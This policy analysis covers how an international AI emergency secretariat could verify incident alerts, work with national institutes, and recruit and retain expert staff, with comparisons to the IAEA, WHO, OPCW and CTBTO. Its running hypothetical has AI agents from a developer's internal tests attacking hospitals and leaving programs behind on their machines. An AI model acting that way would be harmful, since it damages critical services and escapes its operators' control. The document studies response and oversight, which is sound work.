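| Who asks for help | The affected state, directly or through the IAEA | WHO, usually for the affected state |
| Who pays | The helping state, or the affected state if they agree on reimbursement | The expert's employer pays the salary, and WHO normally pays for travel and living costs |
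| How fast | No fixed time | No fixed time, but some teams can leave within 48 hours |

States that have joined the convention on nuclear assistance are expected to meet their obligation to identify experts, equipment and materials they could lend by registering them in RANET. The IAEA's *Prepared to Respond*, a brochure from about 2020, says that 33 countries had registered. Around 120 states and organisations had joined the convention by then, so only about a quarter had registered. Some of the rest had little to offer, but an AI secretariat should still expect far fewer states to offer help than to sign an agreement.

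When a state asks for help, other states decide whether they can provide it and on what terms, and the IAEA coordinates the arrangements. Experts can travel to the site or work from their own countries, for example by interpreting measurements. Because help comes only on request, no state has to accept a foreign team it doesn't want, but a state that doesn't want outsiders to see what happened can also choose not to ask.

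GOARN, which has existed since 2000, is the closer model for AI because most of the people who could help work for institutes, universities and non-profit groups. WHO describes what it needs, the institutions offer staff, and WHO chooses among them. Since employers keep paying the salaries, WHO can draw on thousands of specialists without employing them. But no institution has to release anyone. The UK keeps a public health team ready to leave within 48 hours, while most partners have to find people who can leave their normal work.

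The SARS epidemic of 2003 shows why travel time is often not the main problem. A WHO team reached Beijing on 23 February, but the Chinese authorities did not let WHO's experts travel to Guangdong, where the disease began, until 2 April, 38 days later. Meanwhile, on 17 March, WHO asked leading laboratories to work together remotely to find the cause. They shared results daily through a secure website and by telephone, and on 16 April, after 30 days, 13 laboratories in ten countries announced that a new coronavirus was responsible.

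An AI network would look more like those laboratories, because experts can read a hospital's logs remotely. The delays come from settling who may see patients' data, who is liable if an expert gives bad advice, and whether the expert's employer has a contract with the developer. If experts settle these questions in writing before they join the roster, they could start work within an hour of a call. Otherwise, the legal work may delay them too long to help.

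### The case for only relaying

With outside help of this quality, a secretariat that only relayed alerts would cost little to run. In the invented workload of 40 alerts a week, the deeper assessments take 7.5 of the 13 staff, so five or six people could run the desk if outsiders did those assessments for free.

Relaying also gives the secretariat more current knowledge. A specialist who joined it from a developer two years ago may never have used the models that now cause the alerts, whereas an institute that tests each new model knows how it behaves. To keep its own specialists equally current, the secretariat would have to test models continuously. Judging by AISI's budget, that would be expensive, and member states are unlikely to pay for a second institute like it.

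Secrecy is probably the strongest reason to rely on national institutes. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the US government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Most of an international secretariat's staff are foreign nationals to any one country. If the US would not let British testers see a model before its own review, it would be unlikely to let a team of Brazilians, Chinese and Germans read the transcripts. A national institute can keep the evidence in the country and send the secretariat only its conclusion.

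### The case against

A conclusion the secretariat relays is only as reliable as the body that reached it. The developer's home state may want to protect its company, avoid blame for the attack or hide what its own agencies were doing. A secretariat with no technical staff could not tell whether "we found nothing" was an honest finding or the result of a careless search, because it wouldn't know what a proper search involves.

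States without an institute would also have no way to make a technical case. Suppose one of the three countries with affected hospitals has no one who can read the logs. Its contact point can report that screens are going dark, while the developer's home state sends two pages of technical reasoning that its company's agents are not responsible. If the secretariat passed on both messages unchanged, it would be formally neutral, but most governments would believe the one with the evidence. A single forensics specialist, borrowed or employed, could help the weaker state describe what its logs contain.

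Rival states may also reject each other's findings whatever their quality. The US government is unlikely to accept a CnAISDA finding that an American company's agents attacked hospitals, and the Chinese government is just as unlikely to accept a finding from a centre that answers to the White House. The institutions are also separating. China is not a member of the institutes' network, so an alert sent only to the network would not reach it. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI Cooperation Organization.

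*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy proposal, suggests that developers from the two rival countries review incident reports in a joint working group. The two governments would report an incident within 48 hours if AI caused death or serious harm to more than one person, economic losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour. Each report would describe the model, the failure, its effects, whether it was contained and what would happen next. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties.

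Reviewers from competing developers would understand the technology and have reason to check each other, since an American developer gains nothing by accepting a weak excuse from a Chinese competitor. But they would share an interest in not making the industry look dangerous. Developers would also be reluctant to show each other how their models fail, and American secrecy rules might forbid it.

The hospital alert would meet the threshold for critical infrastructure after an hour, but the report might not arrive for another two days. If the hospitals are in Kenya, Peru and Jordan, none of those countries would have a seat in the group. Joint review therefore seems more promising in the weeks after an emergency than on the first night. A wider group might be useful then, with an expert from an affected country and an evaluator whom both governments accept.

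### Whom to call about the hospitals

After authenticating the alert, the duty officer makes the other calls in the order below. The order starts with those who can limit the damage, because speed matters most while the agents are spreading.

| Time (UTC) | Call | Question or request |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The hospitals, through their national cyber response teams | Are intruders still active, and from which addresses? Please preserve the logs |
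| 02:25 | The developer's emergency number, with a copy to its government | Do these addresses appear in your logs, and can you stop the agents? |
| 02:40 | An institute in a country where it is daytime | Do the hospitals' logs look like the work of AI agents? |
| 03:00 | The institute in the developer's home state | Has this model done anything similar in tests? |
| 03:15 | An outside evaluator on the roster | Can you check what the developer says it searched? |

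Some governments will be annoyed if the secretariat contacts a developer before it contacts the national institute. But the institute would have to contact the developer anyway, and its staff cannot switch off the agents. Copying the government on the message to the developer is a reasonable compromise, and member states could agree to it in advance.

Suppose the institute in the developer's home state replies at 04:00 that the company sees nothing unusual, and the contact point insists at 04:10 that the agents are still spreading. Both may be right, for example if a thief is running copied weights. The officer should ask each side what it examined before concluding that they contradict each other.

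If the answers still conflict, the developer and the hospitals can run a test together. The secretariat picks a time, say 04:40, and asks the developer to cut its agents off from the internet for five minutes without telling the hospitals when. The hospitals then report when the intruders' commands stopped and started. If commands normally arrive at random about once a minute, the chance of five silent minutes by coincidence is

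*e*⁻⁵ ≈ 0.7%

so silence from 04:40 to 04:45 would be strong evidence that the agents are the developer's. Continued activity would be weaker evidence that they are not, because the agents may have left programs on the hospitals' machines that run without them.

The same test can show which agents are responsible. If the developer runs 1,000 separate groups of agents, it can pause half of them, see whether the intrusion stops, and then repeat the test on the half that contains the responsible agents. Ten pauses are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and at five minutes each they take 50 minutes. A company might refuse to interrupt paying customers for this, but it would have little reason to object to pausing its own internal tests, the source of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The secretariat would see only the times, not the weights or transcripts.

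If the developer refuses the test, the officer can ask for an assessment of the evidence from an institute or evaluator in a country that has neither the developer nor the hospitals. It is best to choose this third reviewer before any emergency, since both sides will object to almost any name suggested during one. If the reviewers still disagree, the secretariat should tell governments what each checked and where they differ. Following the IAEA's practice of leaving a dissenting contribution out of the joint text would hide the disagreement from other governments, which need to know about it.

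None of this should delay the warning to other hospitals, which doesn't depend on whose agents they are.

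## How could an AI body recruit and keep the experts it needs?

Outside reviewers are useful only if somebody at the secretariat can ask them the right questions and notice a weak answer. Most people who know AI agents well enough to do this are employed by the companies whose agents cause the alerts, and those companies pay well.

### What the jobs pay

UN organisations grade their specialists from P-1 to P-5. A P-3 normally has at least five years' experience, a P-4 seven and a P-5 ten. Each receives a base salary that is the same worldwide, plus a post adjustment that depends on living costs in the city where they work.

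Salaries at the IAEA's emergency centre are a reasonable guide to what an AI desk would pay on this scale. The IAEA's late-2024 vacancy notice, *Response System Coordinator(P5)*, lists a salary of at least $92,731 plus a post adjustment of $55,546, or $148,277 a year. The coordinator manages the response system and takes turns as the on-call emergency response manager. The IAEA offered $71,335 plus $37,166, or $108,501, for a response officer, who prepares exercises and administers the on-call rota. That job requires five years' experience, so it is probably a P-3, and a P-4 would earn something in between. Both jobs come with tax-free pay, six weeks' leave, and help with rent and school fees.

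The table compares these salaries with advertised pay elsewhere. The take-home figures are rough estimates that leave out pension contributions and assume $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro.

| Post | Advertised pay | Take-home pay a year |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA response officer, undated | From $108,501, tax-free | From $108,500 |
| IAEA response system coordinator, 2024 | From $148,277, tax-free | From $148,300 |
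| UK AISI technical staff, 2025 | £65,000 to £145,000 | $63,000 to $115,000 |
| EU AI Office technology specialists, 2024 | Roughly €4,000 to €6,000 a month, before allowances | $55,000 to $80,000 |
| Research posts at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Often $300,000 or more, plus shares | From about $190,000, plus shares |

UN pay looks more competitive than its reputation suggests. A P-5 official in Vienna takes home more than AISI's best-paid technical staff, and the gap between P-5 pay and the bottom of the developers' range is only about $40,000. The larger difference comes from the shares developers grant, which can be worth more than the salary.

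The secretariat could therefore outbid national institutes more easily than it could outbid developers. But it also needs the institutes' help with difficult alerts, which may arrive at night, and each specialist it hires from AISI leaves that institute less able to help.

The UN's salary rule makes it hard to close the pay gap with AI developers. Under the Noblemaire principle, which dates from the League of Nations in the 1920s, international staff should earn enough to attract people from the best-paid national civil service. In practice, that means basing salaries on US federal pay and adding a margin for working abroad. The rule works for lawyers and statisticians, whom governments employ in large numbers, but works badly for a field in which governments can't match private pay.

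### Competence first, then geography

Article 101 of the UN Charter makes efficiency, competence and integrity the paramount consideration in hiring, and requires "due regard" to recruiting staff from as many parts of the world as possible. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) quotes a similar rule from the agency's Statute, which also requires the agency to consider how much each state contributes to the budget.

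The geographical rule may be less of an obstacle for an AI body than it seems. The IAEA compares each region's share of staff with its share of contributions. By that measure, it was short 52 staff from the Far East and 31 from North America in June 2025. Those regions include China and the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, so an AI body that used the same measure would have a formal reason to recruit there.

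The harder problem is that a small staff cannot represent every country. The IAEA has 1,136 professional staff but employs nationals of only 108 of its 180 member states in regular posts. An AI secretariat of 13 people would have no nationals of at least 180 of the UN's 193 members, and some of those countries would probably argue over each vacancy.

An AI body would probably attract plenty of applicants overall. The IAEA receives an average of 142 applications per professional vacancy, though about 90% of the applications from developing countries come from 44 of the 122 developing member states. But few applicants may meet every requirement. Besides nuclear expertise, the IAEA's response officer needs experience of writing emergency checklists, building custom software and keeping an emergency operations room ready. Nobody has five years' experience in an AI emergency room, so an AI desk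 would have to hire people with part of the background and teach them the rest.

Hiring is slow as well. Zhang and Inomata's 2012 report for the UN's inspection unit, *Review of Management and Administration in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, found that in 2011 the agency took 15 weeks to draft a vacancy notice and another 23 to advertise the job and approve an appointment. That total of 38 weeks was down from 63 in 2008. A recruit who then had to give three months' notice would start about a year after a manager decided to hire. An AI developer can often make an offer within weeks.

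### Seven years at the IAEA

Most specialists who join the IAEA cannot stay permanently. According to the IAEA's *Professional staff*, the first contract usually lasts three years, and total service normally may not exceed seven. The agency says this rotation brings in fresh knowledge and returns nationals to member states with the expertise they have gained.

The Director General can make exceptions by granting five-year extensions, renewable until retirement, to staff whose work needs continuity. Successive Directors General have kept these long-term contracts to about 40% of professional staff, but the share has varied widely by department. In November 2011, 54% of professionals in the department that inspects nuclear material had such contracts. The share was 18% in the group of four departments that includes Nuclear Safety and Security, which houses the emergency centre.

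Zhang and Inomata say the seven-year limit loses knowledge, requires extra recruitment and training, and deters good candidates because the job has no future. Most staff who answered their survey opposed the policy or wanted to reform it, although only 37% replied. Most of the member states they spoke to wanted to keep it. They also heard of two equally competent people whom the agency needed. The agency gave one a long-term contract and made the other leave, because the share of such contracts was fixed.

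The agency calculated that rotating staff, by employing two people for seven years each instead of one for 14, adds €74,000 in costs but saves €150,000, for a net saving of €76,000. This saving is less than a year's pay for one P-5, so it would be lost if each newcomer took several months to become useful.

Rotation caused only modest disruption across the agency as a whole. In 2011 it accounted for fewer than 34 departures, under 3.6% of professional staff. It would disrupt a small desk more. If six duty officers have staggered seven-year terms, one leaves every 14 months even if nobody resigns. If a replacement takes a year to arrive, the desk has only five people for 12 of every 14 months, fewer than the 5.3 needed for round-the-clock cover. The secretariat would have to start looking for each successor at least a year before the vacancy.

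### Keeping the responders trained

Rotation also affects the IAEA's standby pool, because the responders come from the same staff. The emergency centre has reported losing trained responders this way, but it increased the number of qualified responders from 185 to 191 in 2016.

To grow from 185 responders to 191 in a year, the centre also had to replace those who left. If responders left at the same rate as the agency's fixed-term professionals did in 2011, about 9% a year, 17 of the 185 would have gone, and the centre would have had to qualify 23 people.

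Staff qualify in three stages and then take part in exercises every year. The IAEA's annual report for 2015 describes 78 classes for more than 170 responders, with about 130 hours of teaching, or an average of about 100 minutes a class. Classes this short suit people with other jobs. They can teach a reactor engineer to use the centre's forms and software, but they are too short to teach a press officer reactor engineering. The IAEA can rely on short classes because its other departments already employ the engineers.

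Goldschmidt (2010), a former head of the IAEA's inspection department, warned of an "incipient crisis in staffing" at the agency. He argued that it should reconsider its short contracts and salary structure, particularly for specialists whom private companies also want. Private companies want AI specialists more than they want most nuclear specialists.

### The chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has a stricter limit. Its professional staff must leave after seven years, with few exceptions. In 2003 its member states set average turnover among staff subject to the limit at one-seventh a year, according to an OPCW decision.

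In 2023, 35 OPCW inspectors reached the seven-year limit. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) notes that 21 of them were team leaders. Junior inspectors were less ready than usual to replace them because they had had fewer chances to gain experience during the pandemic. A new AI secretariat with the same limit could face this problem if it hired its first staff all at once, since their terms would end together.

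The OPCW has made exceptions since 2014, when it first authorised the rehiring of former inspectors. In 2017 it called rehiring them "a critical requirement to ensure continuity". Member states have since widened the exceptions.

| Decision | Who may stay or return | For how long | Maximum number |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Staff who have served seven years | Up to three more years | 10 posts |
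| November 2024 | Former inspectors | Up to three years | 20% of inspector posts |
| March 2025 | Former staff, normally after three years away | Another seven years | 20 posts |

The first of these, from OPCW (2023), applies only in exceptional circumstances and requires one-year extensions. Member states took longer to agree on the last. *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023) describes five meetings at which they tried to loosen the limit. Most wanted modest changes, but some refused to let former staff return because it might further disadvantage under-represented regions. Their concern was fair, since former staff come disproportionately from countries that were already well represented. OPCW (2025) finally allowed former staff to return, on a trial basis that member states will review in 2027.

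The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban treaty, has the same seven-year limit. In July 2025 it had 340 staff, including 227 professionals (CTBTO, 2025). If all 227 served the full seven years and their start dates were evenly spread, about 32 would leave each year. In a vacancy notice for a personnel manager, the CTBTO says the limit makes succession planning particularly important.

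No study seems to have measured whether staff under a term limit make worse technical judgements. Most of the evidence comes from organisations describing their own difficulties, which a secretariat has reason to emphasise if it wants more freedom to keep its staff. Still, the OPCW's member states wrote the seven-year rule and have repeatedly voted to make exceptions to it, which suggests the problem is real.

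### Budget cuts

Even a good contract gives staff little protection if member states stop paying. After the United States announced its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. In November 2025 it expected to lose 2,371 of its 9,401 posts, roughly a quarter, by June 2026. The UN Secretariat also cut nearly a fifth of the posts in its regular budget for 2026.

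No public figure seems to exist for how many of the lost WHO posts belonged to people who screen and verify outbreak reports. WHO was still screening well over 600,000 signals a week in June 2026, so the work evidently continued. But software does most of that screening, and the count would be the same if fewer people were making the follow-up calls.

On 1 June 2025, 199 of the IAEA's 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier. The agency attributes the increase to hiring it delayed for lack of money. It appointed 175 people over those two years, while 249 left. A secretariat of 13 with the same 15% vacancy rate would be missing two people, possibly the only two who could interpret an AI agent's transcript.

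Member states could protect an AI desk by funding it several years ahead or by writing a minimum number of duty officers into its founding rules. A specialist deciding whether to leave a secure job would probably care more about that protection than about a slightly higher salary.

### Paying specialists more

National governments have already tried special pay for AI experts. AISI adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay, and at the top of its scale the allowance is about half of total pay. This has helped it recruit from leading developers.

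International organisations can set their own pay scales too. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank are outside the UN's common pay system and set their salaries partly by comparison with private firms. They can compete for good economists, though critics regularly object to the high tax-free pay. An AI body with its own treaty could also set its own scale, but one inside an existing UN agency would probably have to accept that agency's scale.

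Paying ten specialists an extra $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, which is a lot for a small secretariat and still would not match the shares that developers offer. Colleagues on ordinary pay might also resent the extra pay, particularly those who share the night shifts. But it would not make the secretariat less independent and may make it more so, because well-paid staff have less reason to please a future employer.

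### People on loan

In a secondment, an employer lends an employee to another organisation and takes them back afterwards. If the employer keeps paying the salary, the secretariat gets an expert it could not otherwise afford.

Britain's Takeover Panel, which supervises company takeovers, has for decades taken many of its staff on loan from law firms, banks and accountants, often for about two years. They give quick rulings on live bids, and the main reason to have them is that they know current practice. To manage conflicts of interest, the panel keeps them off cases that involve their own firms. This could be harder for an AI body, because the panel draws on a market with many firms, while a few AI developers might account for most of the serious alerts.

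Governments also lend people to international bodies. Sixteen states have arrangements to pay for junior professional officers at the IAEA, and they funded 57 in the two years to June 2025. The CTBTO accepts both junior officers and "cost-free experts", more senior people whom governments provide for particular tasks. These schemes are unfair to poorer states, because only states that can afford to pay for staff send anyone. The 16 at the IAEA include China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States, but no African state.

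Borrowing staff from governments can compromise a body's independence much more seriously. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission searching for Iraq's banned weapons relied heavily on inspectors whom governments lent and paid. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraq. The commission never returned to the country. When the UN created a replacement that December, it required the new body to employ its inspectors as UN staff.

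A secondee from an institute could safely help an AI desk with testing methods, training, or alerts that involve neither the secondee's country nor its companies. The secretariat should not leave a secondee alone on the night shift, because at 02:00 nobody yet knows whose agents are in the hospitals, so nobody can tell whether the secondee has a conflict of interest.

### Fellows and former staff on call

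A fellowship is a smaller commitment for an expert than a seven-year move to another country. Since 1951, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run the Epidemic Intelligence Service, a two-year fellowship in which doctors and scientists investigate outbreaks. Many fellows later became senior public health officials. An AI secretariat could similarly take researchers for a year or two and send them home knowing what a useful alert contains.

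Fellows know the newest research, but they are beginners at triage. In a two-year programme with steady intake, half the fellows are always in their first year. Many will be looking for their next job by the middle of their second year, often at a developer. They are better suited to deeper assessments under supervision than to deciding alone whether to close an alert.

The OPCW has also tried rehiring experts after they leave. From July 2004 it employed ten former inspectors as contractors to help inspect sites in their own countries where the authorities were destroying chemical weapons. *The Trial Phase of the On-Call-Inspector Scheme* (OPCW, 2005) reports that their work was excellent, with no recorded breaches of confidentiality. One failed to report for duty and another resigned, but the OPCW easily replaced both. It had assumed the contractors would need no training, but they needed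 refreshers in safety and confidentiality.

Each on-call inspector cost about €61,000 for 156 days of work a year, or €390 a day. A permanent inspector cost €100,000 for 130 days, or €770 a day. The saving depended on the on-call inspectors working many days a year, because half of their pay was a monthly retainer and half was a fee for each day worked. The reported costs imply a retainer of about €30,000 a year and a fee of about €200 a day. An AI expert on the same terms who worked only ten days a year would cost about €32,000, or about €3,200 a day.

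An AI secretariat would do better to pay experts a small retainer and a high daily fee. Each of the 42 people on the rota in the earlier example would work about ten days a year, including training. At €5,000 a year plus €1,000 a day, each person would cost €15,000 a year and the whole rota €630,000, about as much as the salaries of five P-5 officers.

Retained experts usually have another employer, so their independence can change without the secretariat noticing. A university lecturer who joined the roster might now be advising a developer. The OPCW's inspectors signed the same secrecy agreement as permanent staff. An AI roster could copy this, but it would also need experts to declare their interests every year and to confirm at the start of each call that nothing has changed. Rules on temporary staff can also limit how long experts serve. The CTBTO limits consultants to 130 working days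 in total. An expert working ten days a year would take 13 years to reach such a limit, but one working full time in a long emergency could reach it within six months.

### Working from home

Many AI specialists would rather not move to Vienna or Geneva, and reading logs does not require it. ProMED, the disease-reporting service that carried an early signal about Wuhan, has long relied on part-time specialists who review reports from their own countries. Its record shows that remote experts can spot serious events early, but in August 2023 some of ProMED's specialists suspended work over unpaid fees and a plan to charge readers for subscriptions.

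Remote posts would make it easier to cover nights in Europe, because a specialist in Singapore could take the call during working hours. They would also let the secretariat hire people who can't move because of a partner's job or a child's school. But remote staff would need a secure office, perhaps at a local university or institute, because the secretariat could hardly send confidential evidence, such as hospital logs containing patients' data, to a home laptop.

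An official who works in their home country also lives under the government that an alert may embarrass. A treaty can protect staff from prosecution for their official acts, but it cannot stop someone from threatening a relative's job. The secretariat could reduce this pressure by not assigning alerts about a country to staff who live there, but it would then lose the help of the people who know that country best.

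### Shares and the next job

A specialist hired from an AI developer may own shares in it. The UN's staff rules have long barred staff from holding a financial interest in a business that could profit from their position, so the simplest solution is for the specialist to sell the shares before starting. But shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and someone with several million dollars in shares may turn down the job rather than give them up.

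Another solution is recusal, where staff with a stake in a company do not handle its cases. This works only if enough other specialists remain. If two of the six people on call for model behaviour own shares in the same developer, the other four can cover its alerts. But a secretariat with only two such specialists, both of whom came from that developer, would have nobody to handle them.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests conflict-of-interest rules for a UN panel that reports on AI research. Its central committee would exclude anyone who works for a government or company, or receives significant consulting fees from one, but would accept former employees. Each working group of 15 to 20 experts could include up to three with industry ties. That compromise is sensible for a group that writes reports over several months, because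 the other members have time to correct a biased draft. A duty officer works alone for the first hour, so the central committee's stricter rule seems better for that post, with an additional ban on owning company shares, which former employees often keep.

Regulating where staff work after they leave is harder than regulating where they worked before. The UN bars staff who handle purchasing from joining a supplier they dealt with until a year after they leave. The EU requires former officials to report new jobs for two years after leaving and can forbid those that conflict with its interests. An AI secretariat could prevent staff from joining any developer whose alerts they had handled in the previous year. It would probably have to pay them while the restriction applied, and a year's pay for a P-5 is about $148,000 plus allowances. For someone who had handled alerts about every large developer,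 the rule would close off most of the private job market.

Term limits make this conflict worse. If everyone must leave after seven years, a duty officer in the sixth year may question a company one month and apply to work there the next. Most officers will not consciously go easy on a possible employer, but a secretariat that wants its staff to be blunt with developers has good reason to offer some staff a long-term career.

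### Fresh knowledge or experience

The best argument for rotating staff in an AI body is that knowledge of AI models goes out of date quickly. A nuclear engineer who learned how a reactor works in 1995 may still be useful because that reactor may still be running, but a specialist who left an AI developer two years ago has no such advantage. Zhang and Inomata similarly say that the IAEA's rotation policy helps keep its staff as technically qualified as their counterparts at home.

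But much of triage has little to do with the newest model. An experienced officer knows that a developer's denial after two hours means little, knows which ministries don't answer their emergency numbers, and recognises a hoax that uses last year's wording. New recruits can learn some of this from notes, but notes did not solve the problem at the OPCW, which could recruit more chemists but could not quickly replace 21 people who had led inspection teams.

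Serious emergencies are also rare, so officers gain experience slowly. If one happens every two years and officers serve staggered seven-year terms, the average officer has served three and a half years and seen one or two emergencies. With two-year terms, the average officer has served one year, and about half of the officers have never seen an emergency. Exercises can provide some of the missing experience, particularly if they simulate a developer that answers late and a hospital that sends the wrong logs.

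The two arguments mostly concern different jobs, so the secretariat need not give everyone the same contract. Duty officers and the person who runs the rota could have contracts that can be renewed without a fixed limit. Specialists in model behaviour could serve for three years, return to an institute or university, and be eligible for rehire later, as former OPCW staff now are. A duty officer who had worked with one of them for three years would know whom to call at the institute at night and how much to trust the answer.
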